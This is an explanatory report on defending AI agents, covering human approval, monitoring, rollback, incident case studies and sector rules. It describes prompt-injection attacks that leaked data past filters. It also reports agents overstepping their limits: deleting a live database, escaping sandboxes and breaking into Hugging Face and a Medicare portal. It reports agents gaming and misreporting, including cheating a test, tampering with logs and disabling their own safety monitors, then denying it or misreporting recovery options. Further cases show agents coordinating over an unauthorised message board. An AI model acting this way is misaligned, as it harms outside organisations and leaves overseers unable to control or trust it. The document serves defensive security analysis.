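People should miss different attacks than a model does, which makes human approval attractive as a layer. But people miss many attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in the experiment where testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed.

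Together, the person and the check would therefore have missed 110, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent, so their misses overlapped little more than chance would explain. The testers added almost nothing because they missed 86% of the commands, and at that rate even fully independent misses would not have helped much. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual.

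Part of the explanation is what NIST warned about as approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "allow" without reading. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use people approve 97% of the coding agent's requests. That figure is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests switched off.

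Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A high approval rate may therefore reflect deadlines more than trust in the agent.

Many approval requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and 31 involved requests that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

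*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, so even a clear description of the action may not be enough. If the assistant asks to send one patient's results to a registered clinic, the hospital clerk has no reason to object unless the request also shows that the address came from hidden text.

People can do better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of these. They had far fewer decisions to make than a programmer with a coding agent, and the requests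 were in plain language, but no real money or messages were at stake. Blocking 60% would still be a poor result for a hospital that relies on approval to protect its records.

### Asking less often

There are several ways to reduce the number of requests, each with a cost:

| Method | Evidence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow anything inside a sandbox without asking | Anthropic reports 84% fewer requests | It depends on someone configuring the sandbox correctly |
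| Ask about a whole plan | Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but 3% of single requests | A plan may leave out the detail that matters |
| Let the user set standing rules | Requests fell from 18 to 10.9 in Yan's simulated day | Users blocked less of the unwanted behaviour |
| Have a model review actions first | Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands | The reviewer may share the agent's mistakes |
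| Sort actions by their possible harm and whether anyone can undo them | A recommended design, with no comparable test | A wrongly sorted action may run without review |

The 84% figure appears in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which also warns that "always allow" buttons reduce fatigue by quietly widening what the agent may do. The plan figures are encouraging, but users may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they found a danger.

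People in Yan's experiment could set standing rules telling the assistant to allow, ask about or never take four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Surprisingly, they then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment. Part of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the exact difference is uncertain.

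*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often limiting users to either constant permission requests or an AI reviewer they can barely control. Sorting actions by risk avoids that choice. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first applies rules forbidding dangerous actions, then rules allowing harmless ones, and sends only the rest to a person.

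The hospital could let the assistant book appointments without approval, since staff can move a booking. It could forbid the assistant from sending several patients' records in one message, even with approval. The clerk would then decide only unusual cases, such as sending results to a clinic that did not make the referral. The approval request should show the patient, the clinic and the source of the address, with a warning that nobody can undo the action. As the agencies recommend, the hospital's staff, not the assistant, should decide which cases need approval. Otherwise, the hidden text could tell the assistant that sending the records does not need approval.

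### Monitoring and protected logs

Monitoring is meant to detect problems while an agent is working, and log review afterwards. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with system logs. If a hospital assistant reported processing one referral but the records database had logged 200 lookups, this comparison would reveal the discrepancy, which a monitor that read only the assistant's summary would miss.

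The agent must not be able to alter the logs. The hospital could have the database and mail server send their log entries to a separate computer, where the assistant's account cannot change or delete them. An attacker who hijacks the assistant could still add misleading entries by making it do pointless things, but could not remove the evidence of the 200 lookups.

Logs can have gaps because, as the agencies warn, tools may operate outside the area an organisation monitors. The agencies also note that agents produce large, repetitive logs in which an important entry is easy to miss. If a hospital uses a model to search the logs, they may contain the referral's hidden text, which could mislead that model too. The hidden text would not affect a simple count of lookups per referral.

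Someone also has to be able to stop the agent. In a July statement on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended mechanisms to interrupt or halt them, along with live monitoring and alerts. Some stops can be automatic. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, hands control to a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The hospital could similarly suspend the assistant's access to records after two refused lookups, before the attacker finds a wording that works. The hospital also needs a way to continue booking appointments by hand, or staff will hesitate to stop the assistant.

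### Rollback and backups

Rollback means returning the agent to an earlier version that worked properly. For an AI deployment, that includes the system prompt, tools, permissions and memory as well as the model. If the referral had planted an instruction in the assistant's memory to copy an outside address on future emails, going back to last month's model would not remove it. The hospital would have to restore the memory to its state before the referral arrived, using the protected log to find when that was.

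Backups do the same for data, as long as the agent cannot alter them. Restoring last night's backup of the appointments would undo the assistant's false cancellations, but it would also erase every genuine booking made since. A record of each change, with its old and new values, lets staff reverse only the assistant's changes.

Many harms remain after the data is restored. A patient who missed an operation because of a false cancellation has still missed it, and nobody can take back leaked records. The Australian Signals Directorate says organisations should be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse an agent's actions. Where reversal is impossible, the layers that act beforehand have to be stronger. The hospital can use a fairly permissive check on bookings, but it needs a stricter one on outgoing records.

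### Can more layers make things worse?

More layers mean more software to configure and more ways for harmless work to fail. If five layers each independently stop 2% of genuine referrals by mistake, staff will need to attend to about 10% of referrals. The agencies warn that the parts of an agent system depend closely on one another, so a small incompatibility can cause a wider failure.

Chen and colleagues tested an agent that, without any defence, completed 80% of ordinary tasks and fell to 13.3% of standard attacks. With two layers, one marking the boundaries of outside text and one restricting the available tools, the agent still completed 77.5% of tasks, and only 0.4% of standard attacks succeeded. A combination of four layers stopped every standard attack, but the agent completed only 5% of tasks. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each combination, 8% succeeded against each.

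The four-layer combination therefore looked perfectly secure in the standard test largely because the agent could hardly do anything. Of its 38 failures on ordinary tasks, 30 came from the layers interfering with one another. In a related test, a layer that marked outside text added symbols to a file's number, so the agent asked for a file that did not exist. The same could happen to patient numbers in a referral. Preserving information that later layers needed raised the four-layer combination's task completion rate from 5% to 35%, still less than half the two-layer combination's rate.

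False confidence is harder to measure, but there are signs of it. People in Yan's experiment felt equally in control whichever method they used, although those with standing rules blocked less. A clerk who knows the hospital has an injection filter may also read requests less carefully, so the filter would weaken the human layer behind it.

The objection applies strongly to adding a third or fourth model to read the same text, but only weakly to limiting where the assistant can send email, because that limit is easy to understand and does not alter anything the other layers rely on. Chen and colleagues also found that repair is possible. A coding agent using rules they had derived from earlier failures raised the completion of ordinary tasks from 85.4% to 100% across six new combinations, and none of the attacks in that test succeeded.

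A hospital can find out which layers are worth having by testing the whole system with both harmless and malicious referrals, then switching off one layer at a time. The test should run for many rounds, because a short one can miss leaks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, one defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds but 3.8% over 277. If removing a layer changes nothing, the layer may be redundant, or it may still stop attacks when another layer is misconfigured. The hospital should also test each layer with the others switched off, and keep a seemingly redundant one only if it works alone and rarely stops a genuine referral.

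## What do incidents with AI systems show about the principles?

Tests of a deployment's defensive layers cover only the failures that the testers thought of. Incidents reveal others, although accounts of them are often incomplete and usually come from the company whose system failed.

### Emails that hijacked assistants

In 2025 Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and files. An attacker could exploit the flaw, known as EchoLeak, by sending an employee an email with instructions for the assistant, and the employee did not have to click on anything. In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions, collected data from elsewhere in the organisation and put it into a web request that the attacker could read.

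EchoLeak combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, the three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. Copilot already had several layers of defence, but according to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past its injection filter, its removal of outside links and its list of permitted web addresses. It evaded the list by sending the data through a Microsoft service that was on it. PromptArmor later used Anthropic's servers in much the same way with Claude Cowork.

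Stricter least privilege would have stopped the attack. If Copilot had lost access to internal files whenever it read an outsider's email, the instructions in that email could not have made it leak them. But Copilot then could not have compared a customer's complaint with the customer's contract, which is the kind of job people buy it for.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers. The evidence for the flaw is strong because Microsoft confirmed it. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, although the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

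A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no public evidence of victims. A company that uses a hosted agent can review a leak like this only if the provider keeps suitable logs and shares them.

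### Tokens stolen from a chat agent's supplier

In August 2025 attackers stole data from many companies without deceiving a model. Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams made by Salesloft, used OAuth tokens to connect to its customers' Salesforce accounts, where those companies store records about their own customers. Attackers obtained the tokens and used them to export large volumes of data between 8 August and at least 18 August. Google's threat analysts told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

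The thieves used genuine tokens, so Salesforce's ordinary login checks could not distinguish them from Drift, and an injection filter would have made no difference. Tying each token to a private key on Drift's servers would have made it useless elsewhere, unless the attackers had taken the keys too. Least privilege would also have helped, because a chat agent that looks up one visitor at a time does not need to export whole tables. A limit on the size of each request would have reduced the loss.

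The attackers also had refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Short-lived access tokens therefore offer little protection unless a company also protects the refresh tokens and can cancel them quickly.

Cancelling Drift's access to Salesforce ended the thefts. The security company Field Effect reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and cut all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, 12 days after the first known theft. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also compromised tokens for Drift Email, which gave them limited access to some customers' Google Workspace accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift and to check those systems for intruders. Companies without an up-to-date inventory of their agents' connections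 had to find out what they had connected before they could start.

The thefts almost certainly happened, because Google, Salesloft and Salesforce all investigated them or acted on them. The number of victims is less certain, since the figure of 700 covers organisations that might have lost data. Google attributed the campaign to a group it calls UNC6395, but an extortion group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility.

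In 2026 attackers also reached agents through malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace. Keeping valuable credentials away from an agent would have limited the harm even after its owner installed one of these skills. The packages are good evidence that the campaigns took place, but it is much harder to establish how many people lost anything.

### A deleted database

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code. It deleted the app's live database of business executives anyway, then wrongly reported that restoring an earlier version would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

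Lemkin's ban was only text for the model to read, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database. Under least privilege, the agent would have worked on a separate development copy, with no access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating the development and live databases automatically. It also improved its tools for restoring earlier versions and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

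Recovery was the layer that worked, but the agent's false statement could easily have persuaded a less persistent customer to give up. Staff should therefore find out what backups exist from the backup system or the people who run it, not from the agent that caused the damage.

Records of even this simple case conflict. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes an article based on an interview with Masad that says Replit recovered the data. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident entry written partly by AI, refers to permanent data loss. It also says the agent fabricated data to cover up its error, a motive that would be very hard to prove. Anyone counting incidents from such entries would classify this one as irreversible harm.

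### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

An agent with too much access can do conspicuous damage, such as deleting a database, but it can also switch off the safeguards that would reveal what else it has done.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases from the same week in which its agents disabled their own safety monitors. On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while it was fixing a testing system. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), it had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat application. It may have treated the alerts as such messages. Three days later an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, and then told the programmer that it had not.

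OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. The answer is important for predicting what they will do in future, but in either case neither agent should have had permission to change the monitoring, because neither job required it. A monitor that runs outside the agent's environment, under an account the agent cannot use, keeps working however the agent interprets its instructions.

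OpenAI found several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Apparently some of its systems let agents start work without being monitored. The company could instead block any agent whose monitor is not reporting, but a broken monitor would then halt legitimate work, which might tempt engineers to create exceptions.

Many news organisations covered these cases, including ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), but they all relied on OpenAI's own report, so their agreement adds little evidence. OpenAI has no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing story, though it might want to understate its seriousness. *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report published in Deccan Chronicle, notes that the company did not rank these incidents among its most severe.

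### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, the agents left a sandboxed test environment, gained access to the internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours, they developed a method of cheating that worked throughout the ExploitGym test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept their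 cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The sandboxes were meant to separate the agents, but the agents had found somewhere to leave messages, so one agent could share a discovery with all the others. The support agent in the joint guidance had the same weakness on a much smaller scale, because its owner had not properly isolated it from the billing and refund agents.

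Least privilege was hard to apply in the usual way because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, and OpenAI could not simply take away the agents' hacking tools. But it could have run the test on a network with no route to the internet and blocked every channel between sandboxes. An automatic stop would have added a useful layer, since the agents' unexpected messages were a clear sign of trouble and the activity went on for days.

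The investigation was limited. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could redact their report, though METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Even so, the outside investigators corrected OpenAI's explanation, relayed by The Decoder, that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

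### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, but nobody noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions through the public interface without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test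 file.

Both organisations lacked safeguards that would have prevented this. The research needed published figures, so OpenAI could have given the agent a tool that only searched and read public pages. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, had left up a public page that let anyone run instructions on its server. Fixing that flaw would also have protected the server from human attackers. Keeping internal files off a server that only needs to publish statistics would have limited what an intruder could read.

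No safeguard stopped the agent once it was inside, and the discovery took weeks:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
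| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. OpenAI was responsible for most of it, including the four weeks between documenting the breach and sending the email. But Services Australia had not detected the intrusion either, and learned of it only from OpenAI, whose agent was responsible. Both organisations needed their own monitoring because each could see different parts of what the agent was doing.

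The timeline is reliable because it comes from messages written at the time. The extent of the agent's access is less certain because the account of it comes from OpenAI's own review. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or credentials.

Other companies' models have also attacked outsiders. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Evaluators could have studied it more safely with an imitation GitHub inside the test environment.

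### Does ordinary isolation still hold?

Engineers built most sandboxes and internal networks to contain faulty programs and human intruders. An agent can keep trying different ways out for hours at little expense, whereas a faulty program does not try to escape and a human intruder gets tired and costs money.

AISI's Zero Energy test measures how far current models can get into the simulated network of a fictional research company, which has separate account systems for its corporate, management and research computers. The network's defences were better than those of many real companies, and included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual computers. Each model started on a machine with network access but no account on the company's systems. Its goal was to gain control of the research computers, and AISI had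 not planted a route to them.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not observed in its earlier simulations.

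Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company would be:

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models with their safeguards off | The public versions may refuse to carry out an attack |
| Neither people nor AI responded to alerts | Nobody could disconnect a model during a run of many hours |
| A router error let models pose as machines inside the network | They could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers |
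| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off | Stealing credentials was probably easier |
| The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Some flaws with available fixes may have remained |

The router error is a good argument for zero trust. The models gained an advantage because their connections appeared to come from inside the network. That advantage would have been smaller if the network had relied less on location to decide which connections to trust.

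The test may also have been harder because the simulated company had no real users to trick and none of the neglected old systems that most organisations accumulate. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

The most important condition is probably that nobody responded to alerts. Preventive layers slowed GPT-6.2 Astra down for 15 hours in a typical run, which would give a security team a reasonable chance to notice and cut it off, though AISI did not test whether a team would succeed. A company that checks its alerts once a day would have little chance, even with the same technical defences.

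Tests of isolation also go out of date quickly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that no model had finished AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026. Anyone who had used GPT-5.6 Sol to check the Zero Energy network would have concluded that it was secure.

Zero Energy measures what models can do when told to attack. A company that gives an agent ordinary work also needs to know how often the agent will exploit a security weakness. Anthropic tests this in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in these tests, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

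The large drop suggests that developers can make models much less inclined to leave a sandbox, which work on the sandbox itself would not do. But 3.1% is still too high to rely on the model staying inside, since an agent that behaved this way would use something from outside the sandbox in about 31 of every 1,000 jobs with similar openings. The rate in real work could be lower, because most sandboxes have fewer openings. It could also be higher, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

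Ordinary isolation therefore cannot be the only barrier around the strongest current models. It is probably still adequate for weaker models that do routine work, and it still delays stronger ones. How much the delay helps depends on what the agent could find outside the sandbox and whether anyone is ready to stop it.

### How common are missing access controls?

The most widely quoted survey figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025). With IBM's sponsorship, the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had data breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group (roughly 76 of 78 organisations) lacked proper access controls for AI.

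IBM sells security products and benefits from alarming figures, but a bigger problem is that the 97% figure has no comparison group, so it can't show how much missing controls matter. If 95% of organisations without an AI breach also lacked these controls, their absence would explain very little about who suffers a breach. If only 40% lacked them, the case for access controls would be very strong.

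The 13% comes from a sample in which every organisation had suffered some kind of data breach, so it is not an estimate of how many businesses in general have had an AI system compromised. The survey period also ended before the 2026 incidents, and agents during that period had less access and were worse at hacking.

### What incidents cannot show

Successful safeguards rarely produce an incident report. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare kept the OpenAI agent away from its non-public data shortly before the agent broke into the Medicare portal. The failed attempt probably became public only because the next one succeeded. Studying the Institute's defences may be at least as useful as studying the portal's flaw, but the news coverage and the government's inquiries focused on the portal.

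Hindsight also makes almost any missing control look decisive. After the Drift thefts, a consultant could have blamed tokens that worked from any computer, permission to export whole tables, refresh tokens that lasted too long, or slow detection. Fixing any one of these might have prevented or reduced the loss, so nobody can tell from the incident alone which to fix first. The EchoLeak attack got past Copilot's injection filter, but if Copilot had not had one, many people would have named the missing filter as the cause.

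Incidents are also poor evidence of which companies are safest. OpenAI is prominent in the cases from 2026 partly because it searched its records and published what it found. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Some companies have presumably missed others or not disclosed them. If customers punish only the companies that disclose failures, developers will have less reason to look for failures.

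METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. Those logs would be more useful if they also recorded blocked attempts and how many jobs the agents did in total. Analysts could then calculate how often a safeguard works, which they can't do from a list of its failures alone.

Companies can also replay an incident in a test environment, adding one missing control at a time. For the Medicare breach, OpenAI could give an agent the same research task and an imitation of the flawed portal, first with the agent's original tools and then with a tool that only reads public pages. Each version would need many runs, because an agent that breaks in once may not do so again under the same conditions.

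## How are the principles applied in government, critical infrastructure, banking and health care?

Government agencies, infrastructure operators, banks and hospitals secure AI with many of the same controls. They differ in which controls are compulsory and which operations must continue when a control blocks an action. A bank can hold a doubtful payment until morning, but a similar delay could be too long for a water treatment plant that needs to close a valve.

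### Government

Australian government bodies follow the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), which the Department of Home Affairs administers. The department's policy advisory 001-2026 puts security fundamentals ahead of access to frontier AI (the most advanced models). The department explains in *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026) that these models make known flaws, outdated systems and poor security habits more dangerous, creating a "vulnerability storm".

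Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* lists the topics of an advisory that is mostly about attackers who use AI. They include attack surface reduction, zero trust, patching and secure supply chains. In an annex, the Australian Signals Directorate urges organisations to replace or isolate old systems.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* describes advisories as guidance that helps entities (the government's departments, agencies and companies) carry out the framework. iTnews calls this advisory mandatory, but the department's own description is the better authority. The advisory does refer to binding rules. Since July 2022, the PSPF has required 102 of the 194 entities, including the main departments, to reach Level Two on all of the Essential Eight.

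Home Affairs can also issue Directions that the head of each entity must follow, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. This lets government order entities to remove a named AI product, a power that other sectors lack. Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025) reports that government did this in February 2025 with the products of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

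Under another rule specific to government, staff may use public generative AI tools with information marked OFFICIAL, but not with anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or higher, as Mallesons' *Not sensitive?* explains. If staff follow the rule, a public chatbot never receives the more sensitive material, so a prompt injection cannot leak it.

New Zealand has adapted the Australian advisory for its own agencies. *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), from the country's NCSC, directs them to ten minimum standards, including least privilege. Some agencies must implement the standards, and others may adopt them.

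The closest US counterpart is narrower but binding. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the order to AI, which increases the number of flaws people find and shortens the time available to fix them. The order prioritises flaws listed in a public catalogue of those that attackers have already exploited. The catalogue includes flaws in Langflow, the program for building AI agents, so federal agencies that run Langflow have to patch them promptly.

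The order covers civilian agencies in the executive branch. It does not apply to contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with the companies that run their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

Deferring minor flaws is sensible when there are too many to fix, but risky. ASD (2026) expects attackers' abilities to depend increasingly on how much computing power and time they have. A flaw that was not worth a week of a skilled person's time may be worth exploiting when an AI agent can do it in an afternoon, especially if the agent can combine it with other flaws.

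### Critical infrastructure

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the main guidance on using AI with operational technology, the computers that run equipment such as generators and dams. Nine agencies from seven countries published it together. It is voluntary, but existing safety laws still apply.

When a power station uses a model to predict generator failures, CISA prefers the plant to push readings out to the model, with no lasting connection back in, rather than let the model query a database, as developers in an office probably would. It recommends one-way transfers where data has to cross to the business network. An attacker who took over the model could then falsify its forecasts but would have no direct route to the generator's controls.

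A false forecast can still do harm if engineers believe it and shut down a healthy generator. They can check the forecast against a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or go and listen to the machine. The arrangement also prevents the model from adjusting the generator itself, which gives up some of the efficiency expected from automation, but this seems justified when a mistake could injure someone.

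CISA expects large language models to work mainly on business networks, using data exported from the plant. It says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible falsehoods. For other AI that controls equipment, CISA recommends points at which a person has to intervene, and warns that problems can escalate before an operator notices them.

Safety also changes what a control should do when it fails. If the policy engine in front of a billing database breaks down, refusing every request protects the data but inconveniences staff. In a water treatment plant, the same refusal could stop an operator from closing a valve. Any process that uses AI should therefore be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control at thresholds chosen in advance.

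Operators can be confident in manual control as a fallback only if they have practised running the plant without its AI. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose this skill, and recommends training them to keep it.

Even an AI system that only reads data can disrupt a plant. In the guidance's example of generator maintenance, data collection must not push network use above 80% of capacity, and false alarms must be rare. A few minutes of slow network traffic would hardly matter in an office, but some control systems depend on signals arriving within strict time limits.

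Patching is harder in a plant for similar reasons. An office can usually install an update overnight and reverse it if something breaks, but a plant may have to stop production to restart a controller, and much of its equipment is old. CISA wants regular updates, but tells operators to test AI systems away from production first, moving from simple tests to realistic ones with physical hardware. A new model version needs the same testing, because it may fix a security flaw but give worse forecasts. One-way data flows also help, because the plant can take longer to test a fix if a flaw in the forecasting software gives no access to the controls.

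### Banking

In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined AI at a group of the largest banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. In a letter to regulated institutions on 30 April 2026, it reported that the group's systems for managing identity and access had not yet adjusted to AI agents, and that the institutions did not consistently patch fast enough for the threat (APRA, 2026). It also found that many had no technical means of stopping staff from using unapproved AI tools, and relied on written policy or on detecting use afterwards.

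The letter criticises a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology", which is mostly compatible with the advice from ASD and its partners to secure AI within existing frameworks. A bank can manage an agent's permissions with its existing access controls, but it also needs to detect when a model becomes biased or less accurate over time, which those controls do not measure. APRA found that few firms monitored for this continuously, and that many internal auditors lacked the skills to examine agents.

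When APRA announced the letter, it said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". But its existing standards cover AI risk, and it says it will take enforcement action where appropriate against firms that fail to manage that risk. The letter therefore has more force than CISA's voluntary guidance, though it is less specific than the Essential Eight. For example, it calls for "timely patching" without setting a deadline.

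Its most distinctive requirement is a plan for losing an AI supplier. Some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and few had tested a way to replace it. If a bank used one company's model to process loans, detect fraud and answer customers, a single outage could interrupt all three. A replacement model may respond differently to the same prompts, so the bank would have to repeat its security and accuracy tests, preferably before it needed to switch.

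Australia's markets and financial services regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), followed with an open letter on 8 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Securities and Investments Commission issued letter on assessment of frontier AI models* describes the letter as addressing frontier models' implications for cyber resilience. ASIC called for urgent improvements because AI is accelerating attacks, so the letter is closer in purpose to the Home Affairs advisory than to APRA's examination of firms' own use of AI.

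### Health care

In the United States, the security of clinical AI depends largely on laws about patient records and medical devices. The HIPAA Security Rule, first issued in 2003, applies to health care providers, insurers and the suppliers that handle electronic patient records for them. An AI company that processes records for a hospital is normally one of those suppliers.

The rule requires a procedure for obtaining records in an emergency, which would be unusual in a bank. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need a file to which access is normally blocked. Many hospitals let the doctor override the block and review the override later. An AI assistant should not be able to do the same. In the earlier example of a referral with hidden text, the attacker could have triggered an override by adding that all 200 patients were in danger. A clinician should have to declare the emergency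 using their own login.

A related privacy rule resembles least privilege in that it limits many uses and disclosures of records to the minimum necessary, but it exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment. The hospital therefore has to set the narrower limit itself for an assistant that handles referrals, which may lawfully receive a patient's full history but needs only a name, a specialty and a level of urgency to book an appointment.

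Software that helps diagnose patients may also count as a medical device. US law requires manufacturers seeking approval for devices that can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and fix flaws, and to list the software components. A booking assistant would not normally be a medical device, so two AI systems in the same hospital can face different security rules.

### What each sector requires under the four principles

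| Sector | Least privilege | Zero trust | Reduced attack surface | Defence in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government | Restrict administrators' accounts to Level Two | Use logins that resist phishing, and apply zero-trust principles | Reduce internet-facing systems, and replace or isolate old ones | Keep backups and prepare for incidents |
| Critical infrastructure | Give AI exported data, with no lasting access to the plant | Log AI under its own identity, and approve each new connection path | Prefer established technology where it meets the need, and let operators switch AI features off | Use safety thresholds, separate sensors and manual fallback |
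| Australian banking | Manage privileged access strictly | Extend identity controls to agents | Keep an inventory of AI tools, and harden their settings | Test security, monitor continuously and keep a fallback for critical operations |
| US health care | Limit staff access by role | Identify each user and authenticate whoever seeks access | No direct rule, but organisations must assess and reduce their risks | Keep backups, audit records and a plan for working in an emergency |

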